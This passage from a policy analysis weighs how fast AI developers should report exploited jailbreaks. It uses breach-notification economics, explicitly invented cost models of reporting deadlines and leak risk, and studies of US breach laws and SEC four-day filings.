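| Day 5 | Day 9.5 | $594,000 |

Around day 10, another day of delay saves the vendor about $9,000 in development costs. That is more than the $1,000 a day it loses to attacks before publication but less than the $10,000 a day it would lose afterward, so with a ten-day window it finishes exactly on time. With a five-day window, finishing on time would cost too much, so the vendor lets the deadline pass and users face four and a half days of heavier attacks. In this example, a window that is too short does more damage than having no window.

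This argument applies only partly to exploited jailbreaks. A confidential report doesn't bring in new attackers, so the pressure to fix the problem has to come from elsewhere, such as fines or a regulator's follow-up questions. Attacks are also already under way. If they cost $100,000 a day from the start, the vendor in the example would finish on day 9.5 without any deadline, because its own losses would be large enough to motivate it. But an AI model's developer may bear almost none of the losses when the victim has no relationship with it.

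The attackers' skill also matters. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who searches for flaws and users who decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble. In this model, releasing an update discloses the flaw, and disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find a zero-day, a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. A plausible reason is that publishing a flaw helps attackers little if they could easily have found it themselves. By the same logic, publishing a jailbreak that an amateur could find in an afternoon is less dangerous than publishing one that took a skilled team months to find, even if criminals are already using both.

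### Who pays when a company stays silent

In *Public disclosure of data breaches*, Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014) model a company and the customers whose personal data it holds. The draft develops work they presented at Harvard in June 2010 as *Data Breaches and Identity Theft: When is Mandatory Disclosure Optimal?* (conference program in dblp, *9th Annual Workshop on the Economics of Information Security*, 2010).

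The company chooses how much to spend on preventing a breach (x₁) and, if one happens, on limiting the damage (x₂). Customers choose how much effort to put into protecting themselves (y), for example by freezing their credit. The company's expected cost is

F = c(x₁) + p(x₁) · [i + d(x₂) + r(x₂) + α·H(x₂, y)]

Here c is the cost of prevention, p the probability of a breach, i the cost of investigating it, d the cost of disclosure and related help for customers, and r the damage to the company's reputation. H is the customers' expected loss from identity theft, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that loss the company must cover. Customers bear the rest of H, plus the cost of their own effort, T(y).

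If nobody discloses the breach, the company pays only for the investigation, and the customers can't protect themselves because they don't know about it. Under these cost functions, disclosure after a breach lowers the total cost if it reduces H by more than d + r + T. Disclosure can also help before a breach happens, because a company that expects to have to disclose has a stronger reason to prevent breaches.

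The overall effect of data breach disclosure laws could be positive or negative. Romanosky explains in *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011) that the laws impose a "disclosure tax" on companies while helping consumers reduce their losses. If consumers protect themselves well, companies face less liability and might spend less on security. Romanosky and colleagues show that the best value of α, the share of consumers' losses that companies pay, lies strictly between 0 and 1, since fully compensated customers would have little reason to protect themselves.

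Time doesn't appear in the cost function, but x₂ can pay for prompt notice. A company that bears only part of H will spend too little on prompt notice, which is an argument for a legal deadline. The argument is stronger for jailbreaks. In the invented theft from a parcel company, α was close to zero because the victim wasn't the developer's customer and had no claim on it under any of the reporting laws. The parcel company's y was also zero until the developer phoned. A confidential report to an agency would have changed that only if the agency had passed the warning on.

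Confidential reporting removes much of a company's reason to stay silent. Romanosky and colleagues used a survey of a small sample of companies to estimate that the average breach cost $5.4 million, about 56% of it from damage to reputation and about 7% from investigation. A company that can report without publicity avoids most of the reputational cost, at least for a while, but it also loses some of its incentive to prevent the next incident.

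Skeptics of notification requirements have argued that companies already have strong reasons to protect data because businesses bear most of the cost of fraud. *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches* puts the annual cost of identity theft and related fraud at $55 billion and estimates that businesses bear $50 billion of it directly. But those businesses include banks, card issuers and merchants, and the company that lost the data may not be among them. The argument is even weaker for a model developer whose users steal from someone else.

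Reporting laws are also hard to enforce. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a regulator that audits companies and fines those that fail to report, but can't tell from an audit whether a company concealed a breach or never noticed it. A heavy fine therefore also punishes honest companies that missed a breach, while a light one does little to deter concealment. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help, Laube and Böhme find that it may be hard to set a fine at which the law does more good than harm.

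An earlier model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) suggests that companies required to share information will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift spending back toward prevention. For AI models, extra spending on detection might be welcome, because much of the total delay can come before detection. However, a developer that faces fines for late reports but none for failing to look for attacks may choose not to look very hard.

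### Different aims need different deadlines

A deadline also depends on what the notice is for. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, identify four aims of breach-notification laws: deterring poor security, letting people limit the harm, getting information to regulators and experts, and respecting the autonomy of the people affected. They divide the information aim into immediate and long-term parts, which need very different timing.

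| Aim | Main recipients | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting harm | People at risk | As soon as possible |
| Warning the next targets | Specialized response teams | Minutes rather than days |
| Improving security standards | Regulators and security experts | 30–45 days |
| Deterring poor security | The public and regulators | 30–45 days |

Notice can come later if its aim is deterrence, because bad publicity hurts a company whenever it comes. People who need to cancel a card need notice quickly, and Verstraete and Zarsky suggest that the 14 to 30 days in most US breach laws may be too long for them. They don't give a number of hours for the fourth aim, but they propose that in egregious cases the notice should admit wrongdoing and include an apology.

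These aims also conflict. A notice that publicly shames a company helps deterrence but gives companies a reason to underreport. It may also lead a company to pay a ransom quickly, because restoring access at once can keep the attack from becoming a reportable loss of data. Shaming may not deter much, either. Verstraete and Zarsky cite a RAND survey in which only a little over 10% of people left a company after learning of a breach there.

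The paper proposes a law with two tiers. Companies would report every breach, and even near misses, to a central body, and the law could give immunity to those that were not at fault. The people affected would be told only about the more serious breaches, sometimes without the company's name. The paper criticizes the GDPR for pursuing every aim at once but approves of its separate rules for telling regulators and telling individuals.

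For jailbreaks, this suggests setting a separate deadline for each recipient. Victims and other developers with the same weakness should hear quickly because they can act at once. An office that compiles yearly statistics can wait a month for an accurate account. The state AI laws do nearly the reverse by setting deadlines only for reports to authorities.

### A worked example with three deadlines

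The following model is illustrative, and all its inputs are invented. A developer sends one full report t hours after detecting the exploitation. The cost is

cost = h·t + e(t)·K

where h is the preventable harm in each hour of delay, e(t) is the chance that a report sent at time t is wrong, and K is the cost of acting on a wrong report, such as a hospital disconnecting a healthy network. Let e be 40% at 24 hours, 20% at 72 hours and 5% at 15 days, let K be 100 units, and assume that the harm stops when the report arrives. Harm during the detection lag doesn't count, because it is the same whatever the deadline.

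| Harm per hour (h) | Report at 24 hours | Report at 72 hours | Report at 15 days | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 92 | 365 | 24 hours |
| 0.1 | 42.4 | 27.2 | 41 | 72 hours |
| 0.02 | 40.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 15 days |

For example, with h = 1, reporting at 24 hours brings a loss of 24 units from harm and an expected loss of 40 from error. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from error by more than it adds in harm. Waiting from 24 to 72 hours reduces that loss by 20 units over 48 hours, so it is worthwhile if h is below 20/48, or about 0.42. Waiting from 72 hours to 15 days reduces it by another 15 units over 288 hours, so it is worthwhile only if h is below about 0.05. Of the three deadlines, 24 hours is therefore best for incidents with h above about 0.42, 15 days for those with h below about 0.05, and 72 hours for those in between.

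Only the ratio of h to K affects the choice. If a false alarm cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the best time to report an incident with h = 1 would be at 72 hours, not 24.

The model can easily be adjusted to drop the unrealistic assumption that a report stops all harm. If the recipient can prevent only a tenth of the later harm, the best deadline is the one for an h a tenth as large. A single jailbreak may therefore justify a 24-hour deadline for telling the victim and a 15-day deadline for telling an agency that can do little about it. Verstraete and Zarsky reach similar timing through different reasoning.

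### Staged reports when severity is unknown

A developer rarely knows h, the harm per hour, on the first day, but it can hedge by reporting in stages. Suppose it sends a short early warning at 24 hours and the full report at 72 hours. The warning halves the harm until the full report arrives. If the warning is wrong, the loss is only 10 units, because recipients have to do little in response. The expected total loss is 48h + 24. This consists of 24h for one day of full harm, 24h for two days of half harm, 4 for the risk of a wrong warning (40% of 10) and 20 for the risk of a wrong full report (20% of 100).

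The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the incident that occurred. Someone who can't estimate how likely each severity is might choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

| Choice | Cost if h = 1 | Cost if h = 0.1 | Cost if h = 0.02 | Worst regret if h is 1 or 0.1 | Worst regret over all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single report, 24 hours | 64 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
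| Single report, 72 hours | 92 | 27.2 | 21.4 | 28 | 28 |
| Single report, 15 days | 365 | 41 | 12.2 | 301 | 301 |
| Early warning at 24 hours, full report at 72 | 72 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 8 | 12.8 |

Staged reporting isn't the cheapest choice at any of these three severities, but it has the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could cost beyond the cheapest choice. This holds even if the mildest incident is ruled out. Waiting 15 days is by far the riskiest choice because it does so badly if the incident is severe.

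Between these severities, staged reporting costs less than all three single reports if h is from about 0.17 to 0.67. At h = 0.5, for example, it costs 48, against 52 for a single report at 24 hours and 56 for one at 72. Staged reporting can also have the lowest average cost for a developer willing to assign probabilities to the severities. If h is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, it costs 50.4 on average, against 53.2 for a single report at 24 hours and 59.6 for one at 72. Its average cost remains the lowest as long as the probability that h = 1 is between about 7% and 63%.

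The result depends heavily on how useful the warning is. If h is either 1 or 0.1, staged reporting has a lower worst regret than a single report at 24 hours only when the warning prevents at least 35% of the later harm. If the agency filed the warning and waited for the full version, the warning would prevent none of that harm, and the developer would have been better off sending one report at 72 hours. Staged reporting would also lose its advantage if a false warning caused a loss of more than 28 units instead of 10. The model leaves out the time staff would spend writing a warning instead of stopping the attack.

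European law already allows this kind of hedge. The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 use the same 24- and 72-hour stages as the model. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that the GDPR lets a company tell the regulator within 72 hours that a breach has occurred and supply the details once it has them. The paper also points out that companies need time to work out the extent of a breach, especially after a complicated hack or a theft by an insider.

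### What a leak would cost

So far the model leaves out the danger that a report tips off attackers. Including it adds a term equal to the chance of a leak multiplied by the extra harm that new attackers would do before the developer fixes the jailbreak. Suppose the fix arrives 120 hours after detection and new attackers would do 1 unit of harm per hour until then, to victims whom the report didn't protect. A leak at 24 hours would add 96 units of harm, a leak at 72 hours would add 48, and a leak at 15 days would add nothing.

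A public report reaches attackers for certain, so the chance of a leak is 100%. For a confidential report, assume 2%.

| Case | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h = 1, confidential | 65.9 | 93.0 | 365 |
| h = 1, public | 160 | 140 | 365 |
| h = 0.1, confidential | 44.3 | 28.2 | 41 |
| h = 0.1, public | 138.4 | 75.2 | 41 |

The risk of a leak adds less than two units to the cost of a confidential report and doesn't change the best deadline for either incident. For a public report, the best deadline moves from 24 to 72 hours for the severe incident, and from 72 hours to 15 days, well after the fix, for the milder one. The risk of tipping off attackers is therefore a good reason to delay publication, but a poor reason to delay a confidential report unless the recipient is very likely to leak it. The chance of a leak would have to exceed 58% before 72 hours beat 24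 hours for the severe incident, and 29% before 15 days beat 72 hours for the milder one.

Leak probabilities that high can become more plausible when many teams receive the report. If 27 national response teams received a report under the Cyber Resilience Act and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 24%. At 2% each, it would be 42%, enough to make 15 days the best deadline for the milder incident. Sending the technical details to fewer people would reduce this risk. Victims don't need those details, and attackers would learn much less from a leaked warning that left them out.

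Downloaded copies of a model never get the fix, so publishing a jailbreak that works on them would cause extra harm indefinitely, and waiting a few more days to publish would do little to reduce it.

### Which inputs can be measured

Researchers can estimate e(t) by comparing companies' first reports with their final ones, although even a good estimate from data breaches might not apply to jailbreaks. Attack rates before and after the publication of software flaws roughly indicate the harm from a leak, and tests on AI models can show how long fixes take. Records of real misuse can help estimate h, but they overrepresent incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

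K is mostly a guess because it depends on what the recipient does with a wrong report, which could range from wasting an hour of an analyst's time to turning patients away from a hospital. The share of harm that an early warning prevents is also a guess, and it would differ between a victim who can block an intruder and an agency with nobody on duty. The chance that an agency leaks a report is hard to estimate because agencies have little reason to publicize their leaks and may not know about them.

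## Studies of whether breach-notification laws reduce harm

The best statistical evidence on how much harm a notice prevents comes from US state data-breach laws. California's took effect in 2003 and the last states followed in 2018, so for fifteen years researchers could compare states with a law to states without one. Most studies count reports of identity theft, the use of someone else's personal details for gain. They suggest that the laws helped a little, at least in the early years, and that some provisions helped more than others.

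### The first estimates

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that adopting a breach-notification law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. A working version of the paper, which puts the fall at 5.7%, divides the data into half-years, giving 800 observations. Its regression removes lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time, so the estimate reflects how each state's figures moved after its own law took effect. The regression also controls for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit so that nobody can open new accounts in their name.

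This method could mislead if states passed laws because identity theft was unusually high, since theft might then have fallen anyway. Romanosky and colleagues checked and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws earlier or faster than others. Chance also played a part in adoption. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error" and "an afterthought".

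It is less clear whether the 6.1% is a fall in breach-related identity theft, as the abstract describes it, or in all reported identity theft, which is what the regression measures. The FTC's figures include identity theft from every cause, such as lost wallets and stolen mail, and company breaches account for at most 35% of the cases with a known cause. If the 6.1% applies only to breach-related theft, identity theft as a whole fell by about 2%, which would be a modest effect. If it applies to all reports, breach-related theft must have fallen by at least 17%, which would be a large effect.

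A 2008 draft by the same three researchers found no statistically significant effect. Its data ended in 2006, and 16 of the 28 jurisdictions that had a law by then had adopted it that year. Romanosky and colleagues also suggested that breaches might cause too small a share of identity theft for any reduction to show, and that the data might be poor or biased. For example, a notice could prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored.

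The later version had three more years of data and 45 states with laws. An effect of about 6% is small enough that the shorter study could have missed it, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the estimate became significant only with the added data, which is a reason for some caution.

### Separating the parts of a law

Breach laws differ in whom a company must notify, which breaches it need not report, and how long it has to give notice. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* estimates the effect of each provision separately, using FTC reports from 2000 to 2020.

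The method builds on a simpler one called difference-in-differences. In Kesari's example, Colorado had 92.5 identity-theft reports per 100,000 people in 2006, the year it adopted a breach law, and 89 in 2007. New Mexico, which had no law, went from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 while New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer reports per 100,000. The estimate assumes that without the law Colorado's rate would have changed by the same amount as New Mexico's.

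Synthetic control replaces New Mexico with a weighted blend of several states. An algorithm chooses the weights, say 60% of one state and 40% of another, so that the blend matches the state under study as closely as possible in the years before the law. If the match is good, the blend's later figures estimate what would have happened without the law. Because states adopted each provision in different years, Kesari used a staggered version, which builds a blend for each adopting state and averages the results.

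The last column of the table shows how far the blends were from the real states, on average, before the provision took effect. A smaller number means a better match.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Change in percent | Mismatch before adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −4.50 | −5.55% | 0.113 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% | 0.073 |
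| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% | 0.021 |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.66 | −3.40% | 0.026 |
| Duty to report some thefts of encrypted data | −15.65 | −11.46% | 0.030 |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.91% | 0.011 |
| Time limit in days | −7.88 | −9.32% | 0.459 |

Kesari's introduction gives a slightly lower figure of 3–5% for the basic duty and the right to sue.

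Requiring companies to tell a state regulator, usually the attorney general, had nearly twice the effect of the basic requirement to tell the people affected. Kesari suggests that companies may fear an investigation, or that regulators may be better at reaching consumers. Regulators and credit agencies also have more expertise and resources than the average consumer. Regulators can go to court, and in 2018 a group of state attorneys general obtained a $148 million settlement from Uber over a breach. Credit agencies can watch for suspicious applications or offer to freeze a person's credit.

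The direction of the regulator effect is more certain than its size, because the alternative estimates also show a reduction. The estimate falls to about 6% when Kesari drops the states with poor matches, and it is 8.4% without outliers such as Arizona. Reports in Arizona appeared to fall by more than 100 per 100,000, about ten times the average, although the article's list of provisions dates Arizona's duty to August 2018, little more than two years before the data end.

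Most states excuse companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, but many of those exemptions didn't say whether they still applied if the thief also took the key. In states that required reporting when the key was stolen too, identity-theft reports fell by 11.5%, the largest effect in the table. Kesari cites Californian legislators who expected the main benefit to come from companies encrypting their data, not from more notices.

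Most states also excuse a company from giving notice if it investigates a breach and concludes that harm is unlikely. In states without this exception, reports of identity theft rose by about 5%. Kesari doubts that the additional notices directly caused more theft. A likelier explanation is that the exception gives companies a reason to investigate breaches properly and to protect their data well enough to qualify. More notices might also have led more people to report thefts, though Kesari finds little evidence for this. Only about half a dozen states lack the exception, so the result depends on few cases.

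### The estimate for time limits

The 9.3% reduction from time limits is the weakest result in the table, so it is only limited evidence for deadlines. Kesari compared laws that set any limit in days, usually 45, 60 or 90, with laws that require notice "without unreasonable delay", which doesn't show whether 45 days worked better than 90. The mismatch before adoption was also about four times as large as for any other provision.

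States also tended to introduce time limits together with other changes. Kesari lists 19 states with a limit, but only seven had one before 2018. In six of those seven, the limit took effect on the same day as a duty to notify the attorney general, the credit agencies or both. Only Tennessee introduced a limit by itself. The apparent effect of a deadline could therefore come largely from notifying the additional recipients. The effect of notifying a regulator is easier to isolate, because eight states, including California in 2012, added that duty to an existing law without changing any other listed provision at the same time.

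An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, used a linear regression on data up to 2015 and found that time limits were associated with more identity theft, the opposite of Kesari's result. Both studies found that notice to regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, though they used different methods.

All these studies share two problems. First, victims report only some identity thefts, and attorneys general or consumer agencies in 25 states add their own complaints to the FTC database, so those states probably have more reports on record. Second, the laws also affect people in other states. A breach law applies according to where the customer lives, so when California passed its law, companies across the country had to comply for their Californian customers. Some of them probably improved their security or sent notices everywhere, which would also have reduced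 identity theft in the comparison states and made the laws look less effective than they were.

### Whether companies lose less data

The evidence on whether the laws also prevent breaches is contradictory, partly because it is hard to count breaches that nobody has disclosed.

Breaches are also hard to connect to identity theft. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, compared the two across all 50 states from 2005 to 2017, when there were more than 8,000 known breaches and almost 3.9 million reported thefts. States with more breaches had more identity theft, but largely because they had more people. In a Bayesian model that accounted for population, adopting a law still slightly reduced the rate of identity theft. Attorneys general who published the notices they received also helped security specialists learn about breaches.

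One weakness is that Bisogni and Asghari had to take their breach counts from one database up to 2012 and from another after that. Another is that state totals cannot link a particular theft to a particular breach. Bisogni and Asghari note that the US Government Accountability Office tried to do this for 24 large breaches and established a link to later fraud in only four.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in the number of breaches or records exposed between 2005 and 2019. The result was the same when they looked separately at different kinds of breach, such as outside hacks, and different kinds of law. They found a significant reduction in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but none over the whole period.

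This pattern fits the 6.1% reduction that Romanosky and colleagues found for 2002 to 2009. Kesari suggests that late adopters may have gained less because national companies had already adjusted to the early laws. If so, the first few laws produced most of the benefit, and a study that averages over all 50 states would find little effect.

The result on breaches is harder to interpret because disclosure laws also change how many breaches become known. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year, 40 of which become public. If a law cuts the total to 80 but raises the share that becomes public to 50%, researchers still count 40. Security may therefore have improved even if the count stays flat. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues decided not to analyze breach counts.

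Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, studied individual companies and reached a different conclusion. They found significantly fewer breaches at companies after the laws applied to them, especially at those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. These companies were also more likely to appoint IT executives and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. The evidence on executives and controls is valuable because it doesn't depend on counting breaches and points to a plausible way for the laws to work. But companies also hired IT executives for many other reasons in these years, and the study can separate the effect of the laws from those reasons only if companies not yet subject to a law were otherwise changing in similar ways.

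### Whether customers punish companies

The usual explanation for why disclosure might make companies more careful is that they fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* using a breach at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. Criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers over several months, and the company apparently didn't know until the journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach on 2 September 2014.

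Hydari and colleagues obtained data from one large bank on debit-card sales at 302 stores, covering 20 weeks around the disclosure. Every store had the same bad publicity, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The researchers compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that didn't. Angry customers could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby. Sales at the stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to the others.

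The estimate for sales is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so the data are compatible with anything from a relative fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But the method would not detect customers spending less at every store, and the study covers one retailer for less than three months after the news.

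Even so, the result casts some doubt on the survey in which companies attributed more than half the cost of an average breach to reputational damage. If shoppers barely react when a store loses their own card numbers, they seem even less likely to abandon an AI model because criminals used it against strangers. Keeping a jailbreak report confidential may therefore weaken deterrence only slightly. This inference is tentative, because a model developer's largest customers are businesses and governments, which may care more about security than shoppers do.

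### From stolen data to misused models

The strongest lesson from these studies is that who receives a report and which events are exempt may matter as much as the number of days allowed for reporting, though this lesson applies to AI only with qualifications.

Kesari's estimate for regulators gives some support to reporting exploited jailbreaks to an authority. But every state breach law also requires notice to the people affected, so the estimate measures only the added benefit of telling a regulator. The breach studies can't show whether reporting to an authority alone, which is all the state AI laws require, would help. The estimate also combines confidential and public reporting, because attorneys general in six states post the notices online.

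The authority also needs enough staff to act. Kesari notes that California's attorney general had a $5 million budget for 23 consumer-protection lawyers, and that states concentrate on high-profile breaches. An office that receives a technical report about a jailbreak may have nobody who can assess it or work out whom to warn.

The encryption result shows the danger of exempting harmful events. Companies that lost encrypted data together with the key could treat the theft as exempt, much as the state AI laws would let a developer stay silent about the hypothetical theft from the parcel company. The rise in identity theft where companies had to disclose low-risk breaches does not justify narrow AI laws, because it concerns letters to consumers, not confidential reports to an authority. In some states, a company that decides a breach is too minor to mention to its customers must still report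 its investigation to the attorney general. A similar rule for jailbreaks would let an authority notice a series of small thefts without alarming the public about each one.

The comparison is weakest on what victims can do. Someone whose bank details have leaked can close an account or freeze their credit, although Kesari reports that only 9% to 30% of people take up protection services when companies offer them. Victims of a jailbroken model often have no such option. A company that is warned can check its systems for intruders, but a person whom a stranger plans to poison can do little and would have to rely on the police. The developer also may not know who the victims are, whereas a company that loses customer records usually has the customers' names and addresses.

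The harm also develops at a different speed. Identity theft can surface months or years after a breach, so a letter that arrives after 45 days may still be useful, but an intruder using a model's help could finish an attack in a day. Notice might therefore need to be much faster to have the same effect. The breach studies can't show how fast, because they use yearly or half-yearly data and estimate only the effect of having a law, or of having any limit in days. None of them compares a 24-hour deadline with a 15-day one. The data also don't show how long individual notices were delayed or whether companies timed bad news strategically.

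Repeating these studies for AI laws would be difficult. Kesari needed at least five years of earlier data for each state. Breach laws also covered thousands of companies, many of them local, while only a few developers produce the most capable AI models, and they serve customers in every state. If California's law makes one of them report sooner or monitor misuse more closely, people in Texas benefit too, so researchers would have no unaffected state for comparison. They would also lack an equivalent of the FTC's complaint records, because individual reports under the state AI laws are confidential.

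## Evidence on how short deadlines change the speed and accuracy of reports

The dates on breach notices show how long companies take to report, and later corrections show what the first reports got wrong. None of this evidence comes from AI misuse, and many of the notices went to customers rather than an authority. It suggests that deadlines of 30 to 60 days make little difference to how quickly a typical company reports, but that a deadline of a few days probably speeds up reporting. Fast reports also seem to be incomplete more often than false.

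### Long limits and the typical notice

In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni (2016) collected 445 notices that companies sent to customers in 2014 and that attorneys general in California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont had posted online. Of these notices, 272 gave the date the company discovered the breach. Excluding six extreme cases, the average time from discovery to notice was 38 days, and the median was 32.5. Only 18% of the notices went out within 15 days, and 32% took more than 45.

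Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude from published notices that US companies on average took all the time the law allowed. Bisogni's figures are only loosely consistent with this claim. Bisogni counts only four states that set a limit in days, 45 in each case, and the sample includes letters from just one of them, Vermont. Many companies therefore had to avoid "unreasonable delay" but had no fixed deadline.

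Healthcare is a better test because US health privacy law sets a 60-day limit. The letter counts below are calculated from Bisogni's percentages.

| Sector | Letters | Over 45 days | Over 60 days | Share of the over-45 group that passed 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 59 | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| All other sectors | 207 | 58 | 29 | 50% |

Slow healthcare providers were about half as likely as other slow companies to go past 60 days, which suggests that the limit made some of them report sooner. But the median in healthcare was still 39 days, longer than in the sample as a whole. The numbers are small, and the sectors differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that companies treat a long limit as the time available.

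An industry analysis found that fixed deadlines had little effect on how quickly companies sent data breach notices. *Are organizations compliant with data breach notification timeframes* (2018), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, used records from companies that manage incidents with software called Radar. It compared how long they took in states that set a number of days and in states that didn't. Most took about the same time in both. In states without a set limit, 11% were slower and 16% were faster, which the article attributes to internal policies stricter than the law. It gives no sample size.

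Both findings could be right. A company with customers in many states may run one investigation and send all its letters together, and 154 of Bisogni's 445 letters went to residents of more than one of the four states. If companies follow the strictest state's deadline for all their letters, a comparison between states shows no difference. A 45-day limit also can't speed up a company that would have taken 33 days. In Bisogni's sample, the limit could have affected at most the slowest third. Radar's customers had bought software to help them meet deadlines, so probably few of them were slow to report.

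A 72-hour limit would be different because it would force nearly every company to report faster. More than four-fifths of the letters Bisogni studied took over 15 days, five times that limit.

States have added and shortened time limits for reporting data breaches, but delays have still grown. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found that delays were lengthening overall in breach reports published by attorneys general in eight states. They grouped breaches by the quarter in which they occurred and tracked how many of them companies reported in each later quarter, which let them estimate how many remained unreported.

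Avanzi and colleagues measure delay from the breach, so their figures include the time taken to detect it and don't show that the limits failed. Suppose a new law cuts the time from discovery to notice from 60 days to 30, but attackers get better at hiding, so detection takes 150 days instead of 100. The total delay rises from 160 days to 180 even though the law worked.

Detection took much longer than notification in Bisogni's sample too. In the 163 letters that gave the dates of both the breach and its discovery, companies took an average of 113 days to discover the breach. The average was 18 days for lost or stolen devices and records, 158 for hacking and 250 for breaches by insiders. Even if hacked companies had written to customers on the day of discovery, the letters would have gone out about five months after the breach on average.

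All these figures leave out breaches that companies never reported. The four states in Bisogni's sample had about 14% of US firms, but their letters covered 57% of the breaches publicly known that year. Bisogni suspects that many breaches elsewhere stayed hidden. In a 2013 survey of 200 security professionals, which Bisogni cites, 57% had experienced a breach that they did not disclose. A strict deadline could cause more breaches to go unreported, because a company that has missed it may decide that reporting late is worse than not reporting at all. The GDPR reduces this risk by accepting late reports if the company explains the delay.

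### Announcements on busy news days

A long deadline also lets a company choose which day to announce bad news. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, tested whether US companies take advantage of this. They studied breaches announced between 2008 and 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how much other news competed for attention each day ("news pressure").

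Companies can deliberately announce breaches on busy news days only if they know which days will be busy, so Foerderer and Schuetz looked at busy days that companies could predict. They identified these days from the dates on which many companies publish quarterly results, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022). The university says the study covered more than 8,000 breaches, all at publicly traded companies.

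Companies announced 4.44% more breaches on days when the news was predictably busier by one standard deviation. This increase is small, so most announcements show no sign of strategic timing. The effect was stronger for severe breaches, breaches with causes inside the company, and breaches that exposed health data or login credentials. Customers would especially want to know about these breaches quickly.

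The second part of the study looked at share prices. When news pressure was average, the median company lost $347 million in market value after announcing a breach. When news pressure was one standard deviation above average, the loss was $85 million, about three-quarters less. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the breaches, since different companies announced on different days. But severe breaches were more likely to be announced on busy news days, which should have made the losses on those days larger. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to wait for a busy news day.

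In INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022), Foerderer recommends cutting the deadline from 30 days to three. A month usually contains more than 20 trading days and three days contain at most three, so companies would have much less choice about when to announce. The study supports a shorter deadline but not three days in particular, since a one-week deadline would also remove most of that choice. It also doesn't compare companies under different deadlines or measure how many mistakes they would make by announcing on the third day.

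This evidence applies most directly to public disclosure of an exploited jailbreak. A confidential report doesn't move the share price, so the developer has no reason to wait for a busy news day. It might still prefer to report after a product launch or a funding round, and a short deadline would limit that delay too.

### First reports under the SEC's four-day rule

The best record of what companies know early comes from the SEC rule that gives them four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident. They disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing, and must amend the filing when missing information becomes available. Companies use Item 8.01 of the same form for voluntary disclosures.

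The law firm Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found that the first 11 companies to use Item 1.05 were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyze the financial effects. By the end of 2024, 26 companies had used it, according to the firm's *Lessons Learned* (2025). The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and nearly half filed within four, although the legal deadline is counted only from when a company decides that an incident is material.

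That is much faster than the month or so that companies took to write to customers in 2014. The comparison is rough because a company can file with the SEC without finding thousands of postal addresses, and a company that never decides an incident is material doesn't appear in the record. It is still the best evidence here that a deadline of a few days speeds up reporting.

The first filings left a lot out.

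| Information | In the first filing | In an amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A material impact on the company | 7 of 26 companies | 2 more |
| What kind of data the attackers reached | 6 of the 20 companies whose data they reached | 9 more |
| A foreign state as the suspected attacker | 3 companies | 1 of the 3 changed this to a criminal group |

Half the companies amended their filings, mostly to add details. Debevoise describes only one clear reversal, the change of attacker. If the two companies that identified a material impact late had first denied one, there were three. So between 4% and 12% of first filings contained a serious error that the company later corrected. Compared with this range, the earlier cost model's invented error rates of 20% at 72 hours and 5% at 15 days look plausible, but lawyers word these filings so cautiously that they contain few claims that could be wrong.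 Companies may also have left some errors uncorrected.

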